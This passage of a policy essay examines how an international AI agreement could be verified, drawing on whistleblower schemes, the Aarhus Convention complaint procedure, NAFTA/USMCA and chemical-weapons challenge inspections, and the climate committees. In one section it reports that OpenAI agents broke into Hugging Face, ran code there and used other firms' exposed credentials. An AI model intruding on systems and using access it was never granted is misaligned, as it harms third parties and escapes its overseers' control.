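Most of the people who know what the chips compute are employed by the organisations that run them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. Researchers might notice that a declaration misdescribes a model. Data centre staff might notice an unexplained job, and builders, electricians and accountants might know of an undeclared site. For this reason, Baker and colleagues treat whistleblower programmes as one of six main layers of verification, and satellite images as a supplement.

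An employee who wanted to report a violation might be working under video surveillance, on a computer that the employer or the state can read, so encrypted messages would offer little protection. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors secure a building near the company's offices and that the agreement require the company to send relevant employees there regularly. Because employees go whether or not they have anything to report, and every visit lasts the same length of time, the employer cannot tell from the visits who reported a violation.

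Employees could read the company's declarations about their own work and say whether the declarations were accurate. An engineer who knows of no violation might still notice that a declaration omits a project they worked on. A company representative and an inspector would supervise the computer displaying the declarations, but neither could see the screen. The inspector would learn that a declaration was inaccurate without reading the company's code.

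The scheme has several difficulties, most of which Baker and colleagues raise. TSMC and Amazon's cloud division have around 100,000 employees each, so companies like these would send only the most relevant people. A dishonest company might leave out those who knew too much or send impostors. Inspectors could compare the company's list with research papers and social media and test whether visitors had the knowledge their jobs required, and the impostors might also reveal the deception.

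Inspections could also expose trade secrets. To limit this risk, the two sides could agree in advance on what inspectors may ask, and the company could ask its staff whether an inspector had gone beyond what was agreed. But a manager who may ask employees about the inspector's questions can also ask about their answers, which would make those answers less confidential.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants between 10% and 30% of the fines their tips bring in. Similar rewards might persuade someone to report a violation even if it ended their career in AI, but they might also encourage invented allegations. Baker and colleagues propose paying only when inspectors can independently confirm the allegation.

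A government might still keep the secret by confining it to a small, loyal and closely watched group. That group could shrink further as AI takes over more of the engineering, although people would presumably still be needed to give orders and maintain the building.

In the Malaysian case, the web-hosting firm claims to have no AI cluster, so it would not be on the list of companies required to send staff. Malaysia is not a party to the agreement, so it would have no duty to make the firm send anyone. The informant would more likely be an electrician or a supplier's clerk. If their employers were not watching them closely, an ordinary anonymous website might be enough for them to report what they know.

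### Rotblat's citizens

In 1946, when nuclear arms control was beginning, the physicist Leo Szilard proposed asking people to report on their own governments. Seymour Melman and Lewis Bohn developed the idea in the following years under the name "inspection by the people". Governments lost interest once they had spy satellites. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb and later campaigned against it, revived the idea in 1992 as "societal verification". According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Redefining Societal Verification* (2014), Rotblat meant a system that did not depend on technology, in which the whole community, or large parts of it, would help to check that states kept to their treaties and to catch those that tried to cheat.

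Rotblat was writing just after inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden nuclear work from them for years. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian, 2023) explains that he wanted treaties to give citizens both a right and a duty to report violations, and to protect those who did. Insiders could watch recruitment, purchases and the direction of research, while outsiders could notice construction, transport or effects on the surroundings, as the electricity company did.

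States have been unenthusiastic about such rights and protections. During the 2017 negotiations on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, they failed to agree on a proposed "Rotblat clause" that would have written them into the text. No nuclear-armed state took part in those talks, so some of the resistance came from states without nuclear weapons of their own.

One objection is that Rotblat asked people to put loyalty to humanity before loyalty to their country, which their government may call treason. This is a serious problem for AI engineers, whose knowledge may have military value even when it has nothing to do with a violation. It matters less for someone who photographs a building from a public road, although that is also a crime in some countries.

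The Nuclear Threat Initiative proposed a more limited version, in which governments and international organisations would use information that individuals and experts produce, without asking citizens to become whistleblowers or "amateur spies". Governments would still decide whether anyone had broken the treaty. The working group behind the proposal included officials from the US State and Energy Departments, who could be expected to prefer this arrangement. The proposal comes close to filtered participation, but it does not oblige governments to accept submissions from outsiders.

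Al-Sayed and colleagues are more troubled by where outsiders choose to look. The money, skills and satellite pictures are concentrated in the United States and Western Europe, and analysts there tend to examine countries that their own governments already distrust. Their findings then lead to calls for investigation, which prompt further scrutiny. Al-Sayed and colleagues warn that the practice may spread mistrust instead of reducing it unless citizens also hold their own governments to account. Epoch AI's map seems a partial exception because most of its sites are American. But the analysts chose those sites largely because they were big and well documented, and a search for secret ones might soon focus again on countries their governments distrust.

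### What companies have on file

Many of the gaps in public evidence would close if companies opened their records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, enough for ten clusters of 100,000 chips each.

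A chip maker's sales ledger could reduce that number, since it lists buyers who appear in no public document. There are so few chip makers that inspectors would not have many ledgers to read. The ledger goes out of date when a buyer resells the chips. Customs records can help track some resold chips, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a database, opened in October 2026, that uses these records to estimate how many AI chips different countries have. Customs records would show chips arriving in Malaysia, but not which building they went to.

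Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, know how many chips a customer used and for how long. Multiplying these figures by the speed of the chips gives an upper limit on the size of any training run the customer did on them, which is close to what is needed to verify a limit on training. It would not show whether the customer used the chips for training. Even total computing capacity is hard to establish without providers' records. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity five leading developers have, while a provider could use its bills to work out the share it supplies.

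Victims of incidents keep their own records, which can reveal an incident before the developer notices it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and ran code on its systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and announced the incident on 21 July. But Hugging Face had already published an alert the week before, as ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reported. For some days, Hugging Face knew about the incident and OpenAI apparently did not. A whistleblower programme at OpenAI would not have helped, because its staff could not report an incident they had not noticed.

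Hugging Face then reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions from its own logs and others recovered from an outside system the agents had used. It published its account on 27 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). A security firm's routine monitoring had also picked up 510 of the agents' files, which the firm described in SC Media's *Dead drops in public*. OpenAI later identified other third parties whose exposed passwords or keys the agents had used, and those companies may have had logs of their own.

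These records showed what had happened and when, but were much weaker evidence of who was responsible. The first reports referred only to an "external AI agent". The model that did most of the damage was an internal OpenAI research model, which no outsider could have been expected to recognise. If the United States and China ever agree on when to warn each other of such incidents, a victim's logs could show whether a warning came late. An inspector would probably still need the developer's records to prove whose agents were involved.

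### Rivals with evidence

Companies' willingness to share such records depends on whom the records would hurt. A chip maker that reports a suspicious buyer may lose a sale, and a cloud provider may lose a customer. Even a victim can have reasons to hold back. ITPro noted that after the break-in OpenAI offered Hugging Face access to its models for cyber defence. This help was useful, but Hugging Face could lose it if the two companies quarrelled. A developer with evidence against a competitor has a reason to share it, since an inspection might slow the competitor down.

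The accusations that American AI companies made against Chinese ones in February 2026 show how hard it can be to separate evidence from self-interest. They concerned "distillation", which means training one model on the answers of another. Companies commonly do this with their own models, but American developers forbid competitors from doing it with the developers' models. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was continuing to copy American models this way and that people linked to DeepSeek had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

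Later that month Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 (less than 1%) to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms.

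Anthropic published totals and described its methods but withheld the underlying logs, so outsiders could not check the attribution. It had legitimate reasons, since logs can contain customers' data and would show the accused how it had caught them. The three companies did not immediately respond to reporters. Some of the sharpest replies came from others and concerned Anthropic's own conduct. Musk, whose xAI competes with Anthropic, accused it of stealing training data on a massive scale. In 2025 Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

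Anthropic's commercial interest is more relevant than that history, which has no bearing on whether the 24,000 accounts existed. The company argued that the episode strengthened the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported and that would hold back the companies it was accusing. That interest would be a good reason for a verification body to ask for the logs before acting, but not to ignore the complaint, which could still be true.

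Inspectors would also have to determine whether the conduct broke the agreement. Copying could help a developer build a stronger model with less computation, and so stay under a limit on training runs while defeating the limit's purpose. Anthropic's records might show what the accounts asked, but not whether the answers were used in a training run or how large that run was. To find that out, inspectors would need the Chinese companies' own records or information from one of their engineers.

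## What happens when anyone may file a complaint?

The Aarhus Convention, an environmental treaty signed in 1998, lets members of the public start a case against a government. Its parties are the EU and 47 states, most of them in Europe, the Caucasus and Central Asia. They promise people access to environmental information, a say in decisions such as permits for power stations, and a way to challenge unlawful decisions in court. For more than twenty years, anyone who believes that a party has broken one of these promises has been able to complain, free of charge, to a Compliance Committee in Geneva.

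### From complaint to finding

The parties adopted the procedure at their first meeting in 2002, in UNECE's *Decision I/7* (2004). UNECE, the UN Economic Commission for Europe, provides the convention's secretariat. Under the decision, a party can complain about another party or report its own failure, and the secretariat can refer a problem it has noticed. Members of the public, alone or in groups, can also send in a complaint, which the convention calls a "communication". The public includes companies and associations, and complainants need not be citizens of the state they accuse. A new party could refuse such complaints for up to four years.

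A complaint must be in writing and come with supporting information. The committee has to consider it unless it is anonymous, an abuse of the right to complain, manifestly unreasonable, or incompatible with the convention or the decision. None of these grounds lets the committee reject a sound complaint because the matter is minor or the committee has too much work.

Complaints cannot be anonymous, but complainants who fear persecution can ask the committee to keep their identity and information confidential, and the committee may not then share either with any party. The draft superintelligence agreement, by contrast, would have its technical body send everything it received to the US and Chinese governments.

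Many international bodies refuse a case until the complainant has tried the domestic courts. The Aarhus committee need only take domestic remedies into account, and may ignore any that are unreasonably slow or obviously ineffective. It has always interpreted this rule as giving it discretion. It rejected a complaint about a motor-racing circuit in Tenerife because an ombudsman was still considering the matter and the complainant, who expected the circuit to be finished before any judgment, had not gone to court. But it accepted a complaint about Edinburgh's trams from someone who had not used a free appeal to the Scottish Information Commissioner. Both examples come from *The Compliance Committee and the exhaustion of domestic remedies*, a Landmark Chambers post by James Maurici, a barrister who represented the British government in the tram case and thinks the committee should have rejected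 that complaint.

Once the committee forwards a complaint, the government has up to five months to reply. The committee can ask for more information, consult experts and hold a hearing, but it needs the government's consent to gather information on its territory. The complainant and the government may both join the discussion and comment on the draft findings, but neither helps write them. A complainant therefore has all the listed rights that the Malaysian electricity company might want, from submitting evidence to attending the hearing, except the right to appeal.

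In its findings, the committee states whether the government has broken the convention and recommends what the government should do. The Meeting of the Parties, which normally takes place every four years, then decides whether to endorse the findings. It can declare a state non-compliant, issue a caution or suspend the state's rights under the convention, but it cannot fine anyone. If the government agrees, the committee can make recommendations to it without waiting for the meeting.

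Lawyers disagree about the legal force of endorsed findings. *Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee 2004–2025* (Schneider and Andrusevych, 2026) treats them as binding on all parties. Barritt and Leino-Sandberg argue that the findings do not bind states directly, but that endorsement records the parties' agreement on what the convention means.

### Two hundred complaints

*Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee*, by the committee's vice-chair, Clément, reports 210 complaints from the public and three submissions by parties up to 17 October 2024. Had only states been able to file, the committee would have had almost no cases. Governments dislike accusing each other in public, and the people harmed by a breach of environmental rights are usually citizens of the state that committed it. The Government of Ireland's *Aarhus Convention* describes eleven complaints against Ireland.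 All came from the public, and the committee accepted nine.

By the time it had received 207 complaints, the committee had rejected 59 as inadmissible, only a handful of them because the complainant had not used domestic remedies. By mid-2026 it had rejected or closed without findings 35% of all complaints, according to Landmark Chambers' *A cornucopia of Aarhus news*. In *2025 Aarhus Meeting of the Parties*, Bechtel (2025), a lawyer at the campaign group ClientEarth, counted more than 90 findings on complaints from the public and credited these findings with several changes in the law. Environmental groups can now challenge more decisions by EU institutions and German authorities, the Czech Republic gives the public a larger role in environmental assessments, and Britain limits the legal costs people risk when bringing an environmental case.

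These are the successes, which a campaign group has reason to emphasize. *Non-Judicial, Advisory, Yet Impactful* (2020) reports less success. It examined how governments responded to the committee's rulings on access to justice between 2004 and 2012. They had made no recorded progress in 59% of cases and had complied to some degree in the rest. That figure seems to be based on fewer than twenty cases, and the study was published too early to include a major change in EU law in 2021. The study attributes compliance mostly to how well a ruling suited domestic circumstances, and much less to whether the ruling was legally binding.

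Even the successful complainants usually waited a long time. Bechtel wrote that in March 2025 the committee was resolving complaints from 2015 to 2017. The findings before the parties that November included several on complaints filed between 2017 and 2020. One was about Britain's failure to consult the public in 2017 on the bill to carry EU law over into British law after Brexit. The committee adopted its findings in October 2025, seven years after Parliament passed the bill and five years after Britain left the EU.

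A complaint about Spain's Almaraz nuclear power station went faster. In July 2020 Spain extended the life of the station's two reactors to 2027 and 2028 without properly consulting people in Spain or neighbouring Portugal. The committee adopted its findings in March 2025, when the first reactor had about two years left to run.

In *Ten years a chair*, Ebbesson (2025) reflects on a decade of chairing the committee and argues that its careful and fair reviews have promoted compliance. Ebbesson's main regret is that the committee has not provided timely reviews, which the convention requires of national courts.

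### How governments took the findings

The parties customarily endorse findings by consensus, with the state at fault included. In 2021 Belarus resisted a decision about its treatment of anti-nuclear campaigners, so the meeting voted instead. Belarus left the convention in October 2022, which ended the committee's oversight of the government that had perhaps given its citizens the most cause to complain.

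The EU stayed in the agreement and gave way on the substance of two disputes, but only after delaying each for several years. In the first, the committee had found that EU rules allowed campaign groups to challenge too few of the EU's own decisions. In 2017 the European Commission proposed voting against that finding. The Greens/EFA's *Commission's embarrassing reaction on access to justice on environmental matters* reported that national ministers refused, but the EU still would not endorse the finding at that year's meeting. Sharman, in *Environmental democracy under pressure*, explains that the EU claimed a special legal status that set it apart from ordinary states. The parties postponed the decision, and the EU amended its rules in 2021, thirteen years after the original complaint. It then asked for another postponement, of a second finding, on government subsidies to companies. It changed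 the subsidy rules in May 2025.

In November 2025 some governments tried to postpone findings against many states at once. The Council of the EU's *Draft Position Paper of the EU and its Member States* proposed deferring any finding that the parties had received less than nine or twelve months before the meeting. Britain wanted to postpone every finding against every party for four years, according to Day's *UK defies Aarhus Convention compliance*. The parties had followed the same timetable at their six previous meetings. Barritt and Leino-Sandberg recount that the committee's chair, Áine Ryall, told the parties, "We have played by your rules." The EU backed down, but Britain did not, and the parties postponed only the decision on Britain.

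Governments had some reason to complain about the timing, since a month is a short time to study a finding on how a country makes its laws. But the findings were late because the committee had a backlog, and the same governments controlled its budget.

The postponed decision also dealt with the cost of going to court in Britain, which No5 (2026), a barristers' chambers, traces back to complaints from 2013. When the committee asked Britain in April 2026 for a plan to fix the problem, the government replied that providing one would be inappropriate because the parties had not endorsed the decision, although Britain's own refusal to consent had helped prevent that endorsement.

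Governments have also taken an interest in who sits on the committee and how it works. At the same meeting, the European Commission nominated one of its own lawyers to the committee. *Near rebellions and underhand tactics at Aarhus Convention* (Langrand, 2025) reports that Ryall threatened to resign if the parties elected the lawyer, and the Commission accepted a compromise candidate. The parties also agreed to discuss the compliance procedure before their next meeting. In the Council of the EU's *Thirtieth meeting of the Working Group of the Parties* (2026), the EU supports a British suggestion that the discussion might include revising Decision I/7. The public's right to complain rests on that decision, which would be easier to change than the treaty.

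### Too many complaints, or too little money?

The Aarhus Convention depends on voluntary contributions. The Council of the EU's *Eighth session of the Meeting of the Parties to the Aarhus Convention* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the parties accepted an EU proposal to keep contributions voluntary, although the secretariat had only about $20,000 for 2026.

By June 2026, 28 of the 48 parties had not yet paid for that year, including the EU, Britain, Italy and the Netherlands, according to *Call for action to address critical funding needed* (2026), a letter from the European Environmental Bureau (EEB) and other environmental groups. The committee had two full-time staff in March 2025, but the groups warned that from the end of June 2026 it would have only part of one person's time. They calculated that Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Spain had together fallen about $1.2 million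 short of their suggested contributions for the year. None of the five had broken a promise to pay those amounts, because the parties had declined to adopt them, but the shortfall is very small for five large economies.

Maurici accepts that the committee lacks staff but doubts that governments will pay for more. He thinks the committee should accept fewer complaints, above all by rejecting those from people who have not tried their national courts. Britain, his client in several cases, would benefit from a stricter rule. Martins, writing for the EEB in *Aarhus Convention*, blames governments for breaking the convention and then withholding the money for dealing with the complaints. The EEB also has an interest, because it campaigns for the right to complain.

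The cases are numbered in a single sequence, which allows a partial check on the two accounts. The committee had reached about number 100 by the end of 2013, after ten years of complaints, and 210 by October 2024, nearly eleven years later. That is about ten complaints a year in both periods. In 2012 Dellinger, in *Ten Years of the Aarhus Convention*, called the number of complaints moderate but warned that it might overwhelm the committee if it kept growing. The yearly average had hardly grown by October 2024, when these figures end.

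If the committee receives ten complaints a year and 35% end without findings, six or seven need findings. The committee has produced four or five a year on average. The shortfall is about two cases a year, which over two decades adds up to some 45 cases, or about ten years' work at the same pace. This is a rough estimate, because the figures come from different dates and the committee sometimes combines complaints. It suggests that a small, lasting shortage of staff could cause most of the delay, even without a flood of complaints.

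Old cases also create work. The draft decision on Bulgaria, for example, called for a plan of action and two progress reports from the government by October 2028, all of which the committee would have to assess. When a government delays, the committee has to keep following its case from one meeting to the next, as it has with Britain's over legal costs. Martins therefore seems to have the better explanation of how the backlog arose. Maurici's remedy could still shrink it, since rejecting two more complaints a year would roughly close the gap, but it would harm people with sound complaints.

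### The North American alternative

Canada, Mexico and the United States chose a process that leaves governments more control. Their environmental side agreement to NAFTA, the trade agreement that took effect in 1994, allowed any person or organisation in the three countries to complain that one of the governments was failing to enforce its environmental laws. The USMCA, which replaced NAFTA in 2020, kept the process with some changes.

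A complaint goes to the secretariat of the Commission for Environmental Cooperation in Montreal. The secretariat checks, among other things, that the complainant has raised the matter with the authorities and seems to want the law enforced rather than to harass an industry. It also considers whether the complaint relies only on press reports. If the complaint passes, the secretariat can ask the government for a response, which under the USMCA is due within 60 days. It can then recommend a "factual record", a detailed account of what happened that does not decide whether the government broke its obligations.

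Anyone in the three countries may submit a complaint, but at this point the governments vote on whether to trigger an investigation. The secretariat can prepare the record only if at least two of the three members of the commission's council, all senior environmental officials, tell it to. The accused government can be outvoted, but it needs only one ally to stop the investigation.

The council has used its vote to narrow investigations as well as to block them. In 1999 environmental groups complained that the United States did not enforce its migratory bird law against logging companies anywhere in the country. The council agreed to a factual record in 2001, but only on two logging operations in California, which could show little about the nationwide policy the groups had alleged.

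The process received about a hundred complaints in its first 25 years and produced roughly two dozen factual records. It has not been reliably faster than Aarhus. The first record, about a cruise-ship pier on the Mexican island of Cozumel, took 21 months from the complaint in January 1996. One about mercury from American coal-fired power stations took almost ten years, from 2004 to 2014, including nearly four before the council voted. The USMCA now gives the secretariat 120 days to draft a record once the council approves it, but sets no deadline for the council's vote.

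The three governments in the North American system can filter complaints, but they have not avoided long delays, and complainants get less at the end than they do under the Aarhus Convention. A successful Aarhus complainant gets a finding that the government broke the treaty, whereas a North American complainant gets a set of facts and has to persuade someone else to draw the conclusion.

### From power stations to data centres

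Suppose the Malaysian electricity company had Aarhus-style rights under an AI agreement and filed a complaint against China, with its meter readings as evidence. The committee would have to take up the case, even though Malaysia was not a party. It would forward the complaint to China, which would have five months to reply. The suspected cluster could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about a hundred days, so the developer could finish training the model and move the chips before China's first reply was due.

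Delay does less harm in a typical Aarhus case, because the committee often examines a law or a settled practice. A court fee that was too high in 2017 is probably still too high in 2025, and a late finding can still help the next person who wants to sue. Some duties in an AI agreement, such as the whistleblower protections in the draft superintelligence agreement, would also concern laws or settled practices. A lawyer could show from the statute book that the United States had not enacted those protections, and a committee's finding could be useful even if it came late.

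The evidence in such a case would also be public. Aarhus complainants rely mostly on laws, permits, official letters and court bills, so the committee can usually reach a decision without a site visit. It needs a country's consent to gather information there, but this hinders it little. The same requirement would cripple an investigation of a hidden cluster, because meter readings alone are weak evidence.

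Secrecy would be a problem even if inspectors got into the building. Under Decision I/7, the committee's information is public unless an exception applies, and the exceptions include national defence and trade secrets. In an AI case, these exceptions might cover nearly all the relevant information. The electricity company could hardly comment on draft findings that described a military data centre or a rival power supplier's contracts. It would therefore be easier to give outsiders the right to start such a case than the right to follow it to the end.

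The tiny number of complaints by states may not carry over to an AI agreement either. A government loses little when another charges its own citizens too much to bring a lawsuit, but the United States and China would watch each other closely for signs of a forbidden training run. Outsiders would matter more when both governments preferred to keep quiet, perhaps during trade talks, or when the suspect was an ally.

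An AI body could receive far more complaints than the modest number filed by environmental groups. These groups rarely make money by filing a complaint, but an AI company might gain a good deal if it could force an inspection of a competitor, and it could afford to try often.

People who complain to the Aarhus committee sometimes face retaliation, and the committee's reviews take years, which is too slow to protect them. In 2021 the parties created a faster mechanism, under which a special rapporteur, Michel Forst, takes up cases of harassment and persecution. By mid-2026 Forst was dealing with more than 100 complaints. When money ran short, the secretariat named this mechanism as the first service it might have to stop. Engineers who reported on a secret military project would need this kind of protection at least as much as the people who now complain to the committee.

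Contributions under the Aarhus system are voluntary, so a government that dislikes a complaint can legally help to delay it by giving less. An AI agreement could avoid this weakness by making contributions compulsory, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. States could still pay late, but the budget would not depend on what each government chose to offer.

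## What happens when only member states may raise a case?

The Aarhus committee takes years to judge a complaint and needs a government's consent to gather information on its territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, provides for inspectors to enter a suspected site within days, even if the suspected state objects. Only the convention's 193 member states can request such an inspection, and none appears to have done so since the convention took effect in 1997.

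### How a challenge inspection works

The treaty text in *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lets any party demand a challenge inspection of any place, declared or not, in another party's territory or under that party's control. The request goes to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the convention's verification body, and must identify the site, the suspected breach and the information behind the suspicion. The OPCW's Director-General checks that the request is complete, but does not judge whether the suspicion is well founded.

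The 41-member Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It may do so only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31, vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Abstaining therefore helps the inspection go ahead. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The draft superintelligence agreement could not copy this rule unchanged, because its founding council has only two members, and if the United States accused China, neither could vote.

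The timetable comes from an annex to the convention, the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*:

| Latest time | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country | The OPCW tells the government which site they want to see |
| 12 hours after they arrive | The government starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
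| 36 hours after | The government brings them to the edge of the site, if the two sides agree where that is |
| 108 hours after | The government lets them in |

The inspection itself may last up to 84 hours, or longer if the government agrees.

A government could thus have five days between the warning and the inspectors' entry, and for the first 24 hours nobody would have to record the lorries leaving the site. That may be tolerable for nerve agents, which leave traces. Samples that the OPCW took in Syria in April 2025, months after the fall of the government that had hidden its weapons, still contained signs of them. It would also be hard to empty the suspected data centre in Malaysia in five days, since 29,000 H100s would fill some 3,600 servers, each weighing more than 100 kilograms. But an operator could stop the training run and delete the logs in an afternoon. Staff could then carry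 out the finished model on a few drives, because the annex exempts departing staff and their private cars from inspection.

Inside the site, the government may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers, provided it makes every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it is hiding nothing forbidden. An AI agreement would need a different list of permitted measures, because inspectors go to a data centre to examine the computers, which are usually a minor concern at a chemical works.

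The accuser may send an observer, who can be a citizen of its own country or of another member state. The observer travels with the inspectors, may contact the accuser's embassy throughout and can make recommendations, which the inspectors need not follow. The accused government should normally accept the observer but may refuse, and the final report must record a refusal. It also decides how much of the site the observer sees. Neither text requires the observer to be an official, so a government could presumably send an outside specialist. This seems to be the only way a private person could take part in an inspection, and it requires one government's invitation and another's consent.

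Afterwards the council considers whether anyone broke the convention and whether the accuser abused its right. If it finds abuse, it may consider whether the accuser should pay some of the costs.

### Why has nobody asked?

In July 2025 the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirmed that since 1997 no party had requested either a challenge inspection or the convention's other special procedure, an investigation of alleged use. No party seems to have requested either since then. A lack of incidents does not explain this. A speech that the OPCW (2025) published that November listed documented uses of chemical weapons in Iraq, Malaysia, Syria and Britain, as well as numerous allegations from the war in Ukraine.

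One explanation is that states have found gentler methods than the challenge inspection, which is meant for governments that do not want inspectors. The OPCW has sent special missions to Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Syria, Ukraine and Britain under other provisions or decisions. In most of these cases, the government wanted the inspectors there because it hoped to prove that someone had used poison on its territory.

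Bertha (2021), in *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*, adds that the inspection, always meant as a last resort, has become harder to use with each year of disuse. The first one would now attract enormous political and media attention, and an inconclusive result would damage the procedure and embarrass the government that requested it. The accusing state may also have to reveal its intelligence. Another possible reason for the disuse is that the threat of inspection deters cheating, so few states have needed to request one, though it has evidently not deterred every state.

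In April 2018, the United States and its allies bombed three Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead, and questions the choice of one of the targets. The draft superintelligence agreement lets parties use force on their own authority, so it would also tempt them to attack instead of requesting an inspection.

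Sudan is a harder test of these explanations, because gentler methods have produced little there. The United States concluded in 2025 that the Sudanese army had used chemical weapons the year before, which Sudan denies. In July 2026 the United States demanded immediate and unrestricted access for inspectors, according to The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026). It also said Sudan's own committee of inquiry was no substitute for independent verification. Article IX gave the United States the right to request an inspection, but no public report suggests that it did. It imposed sanctions instead. Britain was still asking for less in November, when the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* urged Sudan to complete a credible national investigation.

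Some parties have used a milder part of Article IX, which requires a government to answer a request for clarification within ten days. But in November the OPCW's Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, complained that nobody had given the organisation any detailed information, and asked members to share what they had, in confidence if necessary. The National's *Sudan shunned by anti-chemical weapons body amid scrutiny of army attacks* (2026) notes that two American newspapers had by then published investigations of the weapons programme based on photographs, videos and messages. The OPCW could not act on these reports because, as its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) put it, the secretariat "cannot initiate any investigation".

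The silence has been useful to Sudan. *Aucune preuve documentée à l'appui des accusations contre le pays* (2026), a report by the Sudanese state news agency SUNA, presented Dallafior's complaint as a sign that there was no evidence. It also said that Sudan had invited experts to investigate on the ground and that the United States had not replied. Whatever Washington's reasons, a right held only by governments is of little use when the government with the evidence prefers not to use it.

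### Thirty votes for a nuclear inspection

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 also lets only parties request an inspection, but at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council must approve the request within 96 hours of receiving it. An abstention therefore counts against the inspection, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention it counts in favour. Twenty-two members could block a test-ban inspection by not attending the vote. An earlier draft required only a simple majority, but negotiators raised the threshold to 30 to win China's support.

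The higher bar makes some sense. A test-ban inspection may cover 1,000 square kilometres and last 60 days, with a possible extension of 70 more, so it is much more intrusive than a few days at a factory. The accuser also has less need to rely on its spies, because a worldwide sensor network monitors for explosions and sends its data to every party. If the council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, it can charge the accuser for the preparations and suspend the accuser's right to ask again.

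Nobody knows how the vote would work in practice, because the treaty is not in force. Several countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it, including the United States and China, the two countries whose consent an AI agreement would need most. Both have signed the treaty, which provides for inspections by vote, but neither has bound itself to accept them. Both are also parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which sets a much lower bar for an inspection to go ahead, so it would be hard to argue that either could never accept an inspection it could not veto.

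### The climate committees

Most environmental treaties don't provide for surprise inspections, but they still need rules on who may open a case. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, a party could raise a problem with its own compliance or another party's. The expert teams that reviewed each country's emissions reports could also raise problems. Campaign groups and other organisations with relevant expertise could not start a case, but they could send factual and technical information to the compliance committee once it had one.

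The expert teams proved to be the important route for raising cases. One team found fault with how Greece calculated its emissions, and in April 2008 the committee suspended Greece from emissions trading until it fixed the problem that November. No government had to accuse Greece. But the experts were reviewing reports that Greece was required to submit, and reviewers who read only declarations would not find an undeclared data centre.

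Governments allowed even less when they designed a committee for the 2015 Paris Agreement. A party can refer itself, and the committee must act on its own initiative when a country fails to submit a required document, such as its national climate target. If a country's reports contain significant and persistent inconsistencies, the committee may take them up only with that country's consent. Neither campaign groups nor other parties can bring a case against a country. The committee does not decide whether a country has met its target.

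*State-to-State Procedures before Environmental Compliance Committees*, which draws partly on interviews with three of the negotiators, reports that some governments immediately rejected the idea of cases between states. Letting campaign groups trigger a case was, in one negotiator's words, "completely unacceptable for many". An official note from the talks recorded the fear that outside referrals would make the committee politicised, adversarial and intrusive.

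These governments had a reasonable argument. *The New Generation of Environmental Non-Compliance Procedures and the Question of Legitimacy* points out that countries often break environmental treaties because they lack the capacity to carry them out, and a country that cannot count its emissions needs technical help more than an accusation. But lack of capacity would not explain a secret cluster of 29,000 chips. The Paris committee's power to act on a missing document might still be worth borrowing. It would let a verification body pursue a late declaration without waiting for the United States or China to complain, although it would not help with a false declaration submitted on time.

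### States seldom accuse each other

Most environmental treaties with compliance committees do allow one party to bring a case against another. *State-to-State Procedures* counts only twelve such cases. Nine arose under the Espoo Convention, which requires governments to assess the environmental harm a project may do across a border, two under Aarhus and one under Kyoto. (Clément's count of three submissions by parties at Aarhus may include one party's report on itself.)

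The Espoo cases were all between neighbours. For instance, Montenegro complained in 2019 that Albania was building a small hydropower plant on a river they share without considering the effects downstream. In both Aarhus cases, the complaining state was also a neighbour. Romania objected to a Ukrainian canal in the Danube delta, and Lithuania objected to a nuclear power station in Belarus.

The Kyoto case was the only attempt to defend an interest that everybody shared. In 2006 South Africa complained, on behalf of a large group of developing countries and China, that fifteen countries were late with their progress reports. The committee dropped the matter. Its rules did not specify whether one state could file for a group, and South Africa had not named the fifteen countries in its complaint, although it had sent each of them a copy.

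*State-to-State Procedures before Environmental Compliance Committees* gives several reasons why states are reluctant to bring cases against each other. An accusation looks hostile, and the accused state may retaliate by examining the accuser's own record. A state that has suffered no harm has little to gain and little evidence, because the effects of the breach are in another country. If it brings a case anyway, it may get only a recommendation, after being largely excluded from the procedure.

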